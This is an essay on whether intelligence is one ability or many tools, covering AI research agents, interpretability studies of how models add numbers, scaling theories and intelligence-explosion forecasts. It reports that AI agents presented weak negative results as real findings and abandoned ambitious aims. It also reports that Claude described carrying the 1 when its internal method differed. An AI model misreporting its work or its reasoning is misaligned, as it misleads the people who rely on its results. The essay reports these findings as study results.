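Open-ended research seems particularly difficult for AI systems. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found two groups of scientists who had finished papers on AI but not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, a model that works by itself with a computer. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The scientists then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference.

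The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those of the scientists. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Other AI programs reviewed their drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the scientists later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The scientists scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The scientists knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample, but a rerun of one project with a different model failed in much the same ways.

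*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. Models that fail at whole projects can still help a great deal with parts of them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

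These results are hard to explain if AI has a single ability that works as it does in people, because a person who could prove a famous conjecture could probably learn to write an acceptable conference paper. A likely reason for the gap is feedback. A computer can check a formal proof, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts, and the model can discard its failures. No program can reliably tell whether an experiment answers an interesting question. This explanation favours the contingent world, because each ability would depend on the practice available for it. But research may simply be harder than proofs for AI, even though the reverse is true for people. Later models may also do both well, and outsiders would then have to find out whether getting better at one made them better at the other.

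An average score hides this kind of unevenness. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) imagine two systems with the same average, one failing only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They propose ranking tasks by difficulty and measuring how a system's successes are spread across the ranking. A system that succeeds up to some level and then fails would count as more general than one whose successes are scattered. This measure is more informative than an average, but it needs an agreed ranking of difficulty, and a strange intelligence finds different things difficult.

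### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can't tell from scores how many mechanisms a model has, so some study its internal computations. Addition is a good test case because people know a single method that works for any two numbers. In school, we learn to add the last digits, carry if necessary, and move left.

A neural network has layers of simple units called neurons, each of which receives numbers from earlier layers and passes on a number. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models, including Llama 3, solve short arithmetic problems without writing out any working. Parts of the network called attention heads first copy the two numbers and the operation to the end of the problem. A fairly small set of neurons in later layers then works out the answer.

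Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, or when the result has a certain last digit. Each neuron makes all the answers that fit its rule more likely. Suppose that, for 36 + 59, one neuron promotes answers from 90 to 99, a second promotes multiples of 5, and a third promotes odd numbers. None of these rules is enough to give the answer on its own, but 95 is the only number that fits all three.

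The researchers checked this by switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by following a general procedure or looking up memorised answers. This closely matches Vinding's phrase "just a bunch of hacks".

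*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, found more organised processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity down into "features", patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how they affect one another. Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One combined "about 36" with "about 60" to estimate a total near 92. The other found the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as a textbook would. It had learned to explain addition from human writing and had learned to do addition separately.

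Other work suggests a neater underlying method. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in 2025 that three language models store each number as positions on several circles, along with a rough measure of its size, and add by moving around the circles. On a circle with ten positions, like a clock with ten hours, moving 9 steps on from 6 lands on 5. On a circle with a hundred positions, moving 59 steps on from 36 lands on 95, but the positions are so close together that the model can read off only a rough answer. The circles with fewer positions supply the exact last digit.

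The circles and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 looks like a trick when we study it alone. Beside nine others, one for each last digit, it looks like part of a clock. Whether a model has one method for addition or dozens then depends on how finely we describe it, which is the problem that made the parts claim hard to state in the first place. But even the neatest description is of a method for adding short numbers. It is a long way from a general ability to reason. (Current models can also add long numbers by writing out each step or running a calculator program.)

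Later in 2025, Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues found that models do almost all of this arithmetic in late layers and at the last position in the problem, after a few middle layers have moved the numbers there. A version of a model restricted to this route still did well on many kinds of mental arithmetic, so the tricks at least run in the same part of the model.

### Parts that serve many tasks

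The strongest evidence that AI systems are more than collections of unrelated tricks is that they reuse the same parts for different tasks. Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature helped Claude complete the reference even though nothing in the text looked like a sum.

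Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites activated a shared feature for largeness, which other features turned into a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, Claude gave a synonym in each language. Claude also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. This suggests that larger models find more of what different tasks have in common.

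In 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues compared how the language model GPT-2 works out which of two people received something with how it names the colour of an object from a list. About 78 percent of the attention heads involved were the same in both tasks. The model named the right colour only 50 percent of the time, but when the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they did in the first task, accuracy rose to 94 percent. One test that could count against the parts claim is whether improving shared machinery improves performance, and here it did. But the two tasks are similar, since both require finding the right word earlier in the text and copying it.

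Some shared parts are useful for almost any text. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", which find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, a model with induction heads can predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. This works for unfamiliar names, computer code and even random strings. In small models, induction heads appeared during a brief stage of training, at the same time as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text. Induction heads are a simple mechanism that applies very widely, but a model could not do much with them alone.

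Researchers can also disable parts of a model, much as a stroke damages parts of a brain. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a neuroscience test for language areas to find the units in 18 language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Switching these units off severely harmed the models' language, while switching off the same number of random units did not. The researchers also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people, but found them in only some of the models. Models with similar abilities can evidently be organised in different ways.

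### Scaling as a long list of skills

Language models improve smoothly as they grow. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, over a very wide range of sizes, models with ten times as many parameters had about 16 percent less error in predicting text. This steady improvement might be a sign of one ability that grows by degrees, but Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues proposed another explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023).

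One hypothesis is that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some are useful all the time, but most are useful only rarely. A model would learn the most useful skills first, and a larger model would have room for more of them. If usefulness falls regularly from each skill to the next, total error would also fall regularly as models get larger.

For example, suppose the k-th skill on the list is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². The first skill is then needed in 61 percent of cases, the second in 15 percent and the third in 7 percent. A model with the first 10 skills lacks the one it needs about 5.8 percent of the time, and a model with the first 100 about 0.6 percent. More generally, if the frequency is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the share of cases that n skills don't cover is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. Here α is 1, so having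 ten times as many skills reduces failures to about a tenth. Real language models improve much more slowly, which implies a much smaller α and an enormous number of rarely used skills.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem that fits these assumptions, with many small puzzles, some far more common than others. Their network learned each puzzle quite suddenly, but its average error fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times. The results for real text are less clear. They sorted a small language model's predictions into groups that each seemed to rely on one skill, such as continuing a numbered list. As models got larger, some predictions improved abruptly and others gradually. A gradual improvement could come from several skills that all help with the same prediction, or it could mean that the knowledge does not come in separate pieces. So the theory is plausible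 for part of what models learn but unproven for the rest.

It also gives a reason to doubt that a general factor requires a general ability. If all models learn the same skills in the same order, they differ only in how many they have learned. A model that has learned more will do at least as well on every benchmark. The scores would then show an almost perfect general factor, even though each skill worked separately and none was general. Claudiness would appear when a company changed the order so that its models learned some skills earlier.

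### The bitter lesson

The best argument for generality in AI comes from the history of its development. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that, over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of a subject. Chess programs won by searching huge numbers of moves rather than imitating grandmasters. Speech recognition improved when statistical methods replaced rules about words and the vocal tract. The lesson is bitter because building in human knowledge usually helps for a while and satisfies the people who do it.

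Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) uses this history to defend the idea of intelligence. Critics had long dismissed the idea as a mirage and expected progress to come from experts working on language or vision. OpenAI instead trained one big network on a lot of text, apparently without any help from linguistics, and the resulting model used language almost perfectly. The essay quotes speech recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek's joke that his system got better every time he fired a linguist.

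This is a strong case against building AI one hand-made tool at a time, and against inferring from the parts claim that engineers will have to do so. It shows much less about what a finished network contains. The network that OpenAI trained without linguists still has to handle grammar somehow, and the addition studies show what learned methods can look like inside a network. Sutton himself calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and recommends that researchers build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

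Small experiments clearly show the difference between a learning procedure and what it produces. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a circle with 113 positions, using 30 percent of the possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and failed on all the others. After much more training on the same examples, it switched to a method based on rotations around a circle, which worked for sums it had never seen. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks and found that small changes in design led to different methods, and that some networks used several at once. Training worked in essentially the same way throughout, by repeatedly changing each parameter slightly in whatever direction reduced the error. This procedure can produce a memorised list, a general rule or a mixture of methods, depending on which reduces the error most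 easily.

So the claim that intelligence is a collection of parts may be largely true of what a language model has learned, but much less true of how it learned. One training method has produced skills in chemistry, French and programming, much as a general learner would acquire them, though companies still choose much of the material and add practice for particular jobs. Language models do poorly by Chollet's standard, which is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a child learns to speak from perhaps a hundred million words.

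Most deployed models also lack this learner. Their parameters stay fixed, so they can adapt only by using the information in their context, through mechanisms such as induction heads, or by keeping notes. A person has both the skills and the learner, and can keep acquiring new skills at work. Whether an AI system has a general ability depends on whether we count the company that trains it as part of the system.

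## If intelligence is a set of tools, can it still grow explosively?

The companies that train AI systems now use earlier AI systems to help, so company and machine together have begun to improve themselves. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines improving machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Clever people can design machines, so a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. According to the forecast claim, such an explosion is unlikely because many tools would have to improve together.

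### Two models of growth

Vinding's 2022 essay describes the disagreement with two deliberately simple models. In Model 1, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological growth. Machines quite suddenly overtake people in the abilities that matter most for growth, perhaps within months or weeks. Machines then determine the rate of growth, and the economy doubles every few months or faster. In Model 2, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many, along with energy, factories and scientific instruments. Machines overtake the most important human abilities over "many decades or even centuries", and growth continues much as before. Vinding thinks Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are close to Model 1. He counts Chollet and the economist Bryan Caplan among those close to Model 2, which he finds more plausible.

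His main evidence is that world economic growth slowed from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. The economy doubled roughly three times between 1960 and 2021, and Vinding found no earlier period in which growth was slower after three doublings than before them. Over the same decades, computers did more and more of the work of science and engineering, and they had been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950. If human thinking were the main bottleneck, he argues, growth should have risen as computers took over more of that work.

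Vinding adds that many technologies have little room left for improvement. Electric motors and pumps often run at about 90 percent efficiency, and messages already cross the world at close to the speed of light. The fastest supercomputer was about ten times slower than the trend from 1993 to 2013 implied. He considers each of these facts weak evidence but finds them fairly convincing together. He put the chance that self-improving AI will double the economy in less than a year below 20 percent.

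Slower population growth is another possible explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, a richer world fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas made the world richer. Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* suggests that this loop broke when population growth slowed. If so, machines that do research could restart it, because money can buy more machines much faster than it can produce more scientists. Vinding objects that innovations per person have fallen too, and that a huge increase in machines would require a huge increase in chip and energy production. The need for chips and energy is a real obstacle, but the fall in innovations per person is less of one, since total innovation can still rise if the number of researchers grows faster than output per researcher falls.

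### Intel's chips and the slow step

Vinding quotes an example that the software engineer Ramez Naam gave in 2010. Intel's engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Faster chips can run more detailed simulations and let design software take over more of the engineers' work, which helps Intel make even faster chips. Naam calls the whole organisation, people and computers together, a self-improving superintelligence. Yet other forces slowed its growth as it got larger, as they did Google's.

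The example shows that self-improvement doesn't have to end in an explosion, but Intel's loop was still powerful. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-millionfold increase, or a doubling every two years. He also cites an estimate that research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace by hiring far more people and spending more money. Intel's chips made its engineers faster but couldn't replace them, so progress still depended on how many engineers the industry could hire.

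A small calculation shows how much one slow step matters. Suppose it takes 100 days to design a chip. Better computers can speed up 90 days of this work, but the other 10 days are tests that nobody can hurry. If the 90 days of work become a thousand times faster, they take about two hours. The whole process still takes just over 10 days, so it is only 9.9 times faster. Even if the 90 days of work took no time at all, the process would be only 10 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then:

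overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that becomes 1,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It supports Model 2, because speeding up most of the work a thousandfold achieves little while the rest stays slow. But it also weakens Vinding's argument from history. Speeding up half of a process a thousandfold only doubles its overall speed, while extending that speedup from 99 percent of the process to all of it makes the whole process 11 times faster. Progress could therefore look ordinary for decades while machines took over most of the steps, and then accelerate sharply when they took over the last few. Computers took over arithmetic long ago, but people still did most other research tasks, so both models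 are compatible with slow growth in that period.

The calculation also assumes that the slow step stays in the process. A better designer might find a chip design that needs fewer tests, or run all the tests at once. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November 2008, Hanson began a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself until it outclassed everything else. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for this rapid self-improvement.

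Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He agreed that tools can improve one another, but he thought bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

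The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build better and better tools for their own work. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and the tools never made the team radically more productive. Hanson thought this was because most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

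Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because a mouse helps a designer work faster without making the designer cleverer. An AI that improves its own program, by contrast, becomes better at making improvements. He expected AI to leap ahead over weeks or even hours, after perhaps ten deep insights or just one or two. He also guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

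*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from 2023, goes through the debate and scores the smaller predictions that events had already tested.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or computer copies of human brains come first? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
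| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will advances in one AI project help others? | Yes | Hardly | Hanson |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson, but readers disagreed |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |

The essay puts Hanson slightly ahead. The answer to the last question is unclear because AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, while language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Engineers often share and reuse parts of trained networks. But one reader pointed out that two language models can't directly exchange knowledge, although one can train on the other's output. Another reader gave clear credit to Yudkowsky for expecting AI sooner and with more general designs, and to Hanson for expecting huge investments and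 large projects that sell their products.

Language models don't fit either theory well. One kind of network, the transformer, now handles text, images and speech, as the bitter lesson would lead us to expect, although Hanson doubted that a new design would matter much. Progress has also required huge data centres and many small refinements, whereas Yudkowsky expected a few insights to be enough on modest hardware. Their main disagreement, over whether AI would grow explosively alone or together with the economy, remains open because neither has happened.

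### Many systems growing together

Vinding also argues that an AI would need people for a long time. Most of what people do at work isn't written down, from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading a face, and he thinks an AI could learn these things only by repeated trial and error. Sotala replied in 2017 that this tacit knowledge is a matter of recognising patterns, which AI is increasingly good at. For example, Google's data centres were already highly efficient when DeepMind's software improved their power efficiency by another 15 percent. DeepMind then wanted more sensors to improve efficiency further. Sotala expects companies to reorganise to give AI the data it needs, eventually making much of the old know-how obsolete.

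Sotala seems right that machines can learn tacit knowledge, but they haven't learned enough of it to replace most office workers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reran Epoch AI's test of everyday work with six models, including these two, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Sotala argues that a community of AIs could grow explosively even if every AI depended on others. He draws on J. Storrs Hall, who agreed with Vinding that a single AI would do best to specialise and trade. But if AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, an AI that needed a job done might wait what feels like an hour for another AI to do it, and what feels like six weeks for a person. AIs would soon deal mainly with one another. Hall imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling about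 every seven months.

The AIs would have this advantage only in mental work. Factories would still take time to make whatever the AIs needed. A reader of Sotala's post argued that this delay rules out a takeoff in minutes or days and might stretch it over several decades.

Hanson also expects very fast growth from a whole economy of machines. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he writes that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition of about ten years sometime in the next few centuries. It may then double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. He bases this on the economy's past growth, which sped up greatly after people took up farming and again after they built factories. Vinding thinks the slowdown since the 1960s is weak evidence that this pattern has ended.

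The engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes in more detail how AI could improve quickly without a single dominant mind. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each provide a service such as translating text, designing a circuit or writing a program. Developing new AI systems is also a set of tasks, so AI services can do that work too, and progress speeds up as they do more of it. No system has to rewrite itself or have goals beyond its own job. Drexler's model is close to Vinding's "bunch of hacks", but it includes accelerating progress.

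Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take a similar view in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*. They expect the next explosion to involve many minds, including human ones, that depend on one another. They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence.

### Will researchers multiply faster than problems get harder?

Self-improvement speeds up only if AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. If a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research, the company can run twice as many AI researchers each time the software becomes twice as efficient. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

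Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and the number of researchers doubles each time. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Any number of doublings would fit into four years, though in reality the software would reach some physical limit first. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down despite the extra researchers.

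*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the increasing difficulty of research probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but notes that this finding relies on limited data and simplified models. It finds mixed evidence on whether limited computing power would prevent one. AI researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, and nobody knows whether these experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

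The example also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks, including human labour and the computing power needed to train models, run experiments and operate AI researchers. How serious they are depends on whether more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the idea of many tools into a mathematical model by dividing AI research into tasks. It separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Greater efficiency is like having more researchers with the same abilities. A simpler model that measures research by one number implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford,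 who led the work on the first GPT model. That implausible result is a good reason to doubt that more copies of today's AI would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

Growth can still be explosive, however, if AI learns quickly enough to do the tasks that only people can do now. If the share of the work that AI can't speed up falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, the maximum speed-up from the earlier formula rises from 10 times to 100 and then to 1,000.

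Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he objects to the growth rates that advocates of an explosion assume. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary prediction needs equally strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. And exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess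 ratings, weather forecasting and other areas.

The argument from chess ratings is weaker than it looks, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress can be linear when measured in ratings and exponential when measured in odds.

His point about ideas is stronger. He argues that ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones. But AI could also increase the amount of research, and we can't tell from the drug figures which effect would be larger. Thorstad accepts that research may get harder without preventing modest advances beyond current knowledge. His argument is most convincing against growth that continues through many factors of ten. For example, a well-known calculation in 1960 showed that the world's population would become infinite by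 2026 if it kept growing as it had been, but it is actually a little over 8 billion.

### The record to December 2026

AI companies now spend a lot on automating their own research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents by mid-August. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, but not how much it helps them.

METR, a group that tests AI systems, describes a small experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, each with help from one of two randomly assigned AI models. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain between two models released in the same year. But the experiment covered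 one task with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work AI does best.

Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, according to the estimate in the previous section. By the formula for slow steps, AI could double the speed of a process by making half the work almost instant and leaving the other half unchanged. A doubling is impressive, but it can happen even when large bottlenecks remain.

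AI has also learned to complete longer tasks. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks that the best models complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the estimates given in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling every four or five months. The newest estimates are less reliable. METR (2026) did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research.

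Tests of original research give less reason to expect an explosion soon. In Owen and Bye's test, GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to matching the improvement from the human training technique, achieving 15 percent of it, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The AI company Prime Intellect let several models run experiments without internet access. Some did much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. According to Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch cites, the model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

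These results fit the pattern in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, where AI makes progress on research tasks whose success is easy to check, but not yet on open-ended ones. A single measure of progress can hide this difference, so Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI can automate it. Repeating the ratings would show whether the hardest tasks are also becoming easier for AI. Progress on those tasks matters more for an intelligence explosion than a rise in the average rating.

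The world economy shows no sign of explosive growth. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2 percent for that year and 3.1 percent for 2026, about the same as in the 2010s. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Model 2 predicts this, but advocates of Model 1 can reply that machines haven't yet overtaken people in enough abilities.

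In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that changes in people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects the world. They still expect those capabilities to improve quickly. Electricity is a good precedent. American factories began using electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories. This is a good reason to expect a delay before AI raises economic growth, but a weaker reason to expect one inside AI companies, which can change their research methods much faster than a whole economy can change.

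Vinding expected machines to take decades or centuries to surpass the most important human abilities, which now looks far too slow for some of them. His 2022 essay considered whether skills such as strategic planning or writing code might set off explosive growth. Four years later, Clark reports that AI can automate a major part of the engineering work in AI research, and AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics. Planning original research may take longer, but the length of tasks AI can complete is growing so rapidly that centuries seem very unlikely.

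In an appendix added in 2023, Vinding also predicted that AI progress would probably slow within a few years because of rising costs, limited memory bandwidth and a shortage of training text. That hasn't happened on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where the top scores have kept rising. His prediction about the economy has done better than his predictions about AI.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* gives another reason to expect a gradual transition. It argues that people differ more in what they can achieve with technology than in their cognitive capacity, so machines would take a long time to get from the bottom of the range to the top. But machines can cross a wide range quickly if they improve fast enough. If the length of tasks they can do keeps doubling every four or five months, it will increase a thousandfold in about four years.

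### From many parts to slow growth

Even if intelligence is a set of tools, it might still grow explosively. Drexler describes AI as many separate services and still expects progress to accelerate, while Thorstad allows that machines could have general intelligence but doubts that they would cause an intelligence explosion. Both positions are consistent, because the number of mechanisms in a mind doesn't determine how quickly they can improve. Many specialised tools could all improve rapidly if one training method worked on all of them, or if machines took over the work of making tools. Progress in a single general learner could also stall if it ran out of chips, electricity or useful experiments.

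The parts claim does make one kind of explosion less likely, in which a single insight makes a lone program better at everything within days. If the program's abilities depend on many separate skills, it has to improve most of them, which probably takes more data, computing power and experiments than one program could quickly obtain.

The boundary claim is more relevant to the forecast, because power stations, chip factories and laboratories limit growth however the mind is built. But they would prevent an explosion only if machines could neither expand them quickly nor find ways to need fewer of them. Vinding's forecast depends mainly on how hard the physical economy is to expand, and much less on whether intelligence has many parts.

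## Should the word "intelligence" be given up?

Vinding's offer to delete "intelligence" from one of Gloor's sentences was a recommendation about language. Facts about brains and programs are relevant to it but can't settle it. Chemists were right to drop "phlogiston", but gardeners still find "weed" useful even though botanists don't. Whether "intelligence" is more like "phlogiston" or "weed" depends on what people use it for, and geneticists, parents and AI companies use it for different things.

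### Natural kinds and the word "concept"

Arguments for giving up a scientific term often rely on the idea of a natural kind, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of one or more common causes. Water is the standard example. All pure water freezes and boils in the same way because it consists of the same molecules, so a chemist who studies one sample learns about the rest. The class of things that weigh more than a kilogram is not a natural kind. It includes bricks and cats, and studying a brick teaches us little about cats.

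In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2009) uses this idea to argue that psychologists should probably stop using the term "concept". Psychologists use "a person's concept of dogs" to mean the knowledge about dogs that comes to mind by default when she thinks about them. Machery believes this covers at least three different things. A prototype is statistical knowledge, such as that most dogs bark. Exemplars are memories of particular dogs. A theory is knowledge of causes, such as why dogs give birth to puppies.

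Machery argues that people use these kinds of knowledge in different mental processes. When people guess whether a property of one group also applies to another, they often go by how similar or typical the groups are. But landscapers, park workers and taxonomists who made such guesses about trees often reasoned from possible causes. In another study, between 20 and 80 percent of people, depending on the example, agreed with both sentences in seemingly contradictory pairs such as "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Machery suggests that they used a theory to judge one sentence and a prototype to judge the other.

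If he is right, concepts have too little in common to be a natural kind, and psychologists who look for laws that cover all of them are wasting their time. He doesn't conclude that concepts don't exist, because he thinks such arguments stall in disputes about what words refer to. He argues instead, on practical grounds, that scientists should drop a term that doesn't pick out a natural kind unless keeping it clearly does more good than harm. The word "concept" may make communication easier, but it also encourages psychologists to look for a single theory where they need several.

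Some psychologists object that the prototype, the exemplars and the theory are parts of one concept. Under Machery's rule, two pieces of knowledge belong to different concepts if recalling one doesn't make it easier to recall the other, or if they lead to conflicting judgements that the person considers equally authoritative. Vinding's account of tools has no comparable rule. Machery can also replace "concept" with three terms that psychologists already use, and anyone who wants to drop "intelligence" needs replacements that are just as good.

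### Is intelligence a natural kind?

In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), the philosopher Davide Serpico examines a model common in IQ research and behavioural genetics. The model treats intelligence as one general ability that varies by degrees, like height, and depends heavily on genes. Serpico thinks it encourages people to imagine an inner essence fixed before birth.

Estimates of heritability add to this impression. Geneticists attribute 50 to 80 percent of the variation in IQ within a population to genetic differences, but this doesn't mean that genes produce 80 percent of any one person's IQ. Serpico gives the example of how many arms people have, which genes strongly control. If all the one-armed people in a population had lost an arm in a war, the heritability of having two arms would be zero in that population, because none of the variation would be genetic.

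A natural kind doesn't need an essence. A tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism, even if few members have them all. Serpico tries applying this to intelligence. The properties would include people's results on different tests and the mental processes behind them, and the g factor would be the mechanism. On this account, two people can have the same low IQ for different reasons. One might have had a head injury, and the other might have phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which an amino acid builds up and harms the brain unless the person follows a special diet.

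But the cluster needs a real mechanism, and *g* may be only a summary of correlations. If so, Serpico argues, an IQ score lumps separate things together. He concludes that nobody needs to treat intelligence as a kind at all, and that geneticists would learn more by studying particular mental processes. He compares looking for genes for general intelligence to looking for genes for "escape velocity from predators". It would make more sense, he thinks, to study the separate traits that affect an animal's speed.

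This argument concludes too quickly from doubts about *g* that intelligence is not a natural kind. Serpico notes that Boyd allows the mechanism behind a kind to involve several causes. Mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, describes such a mechanism. If it is right, human intelligence could be a natural kind in Boyd's sense without any special faculty behind it. Someone could then accept the parts claim and reject the word claim. The kind would probably not include AI models, whose abilities seem to rise together for other reasons, such as size and training.

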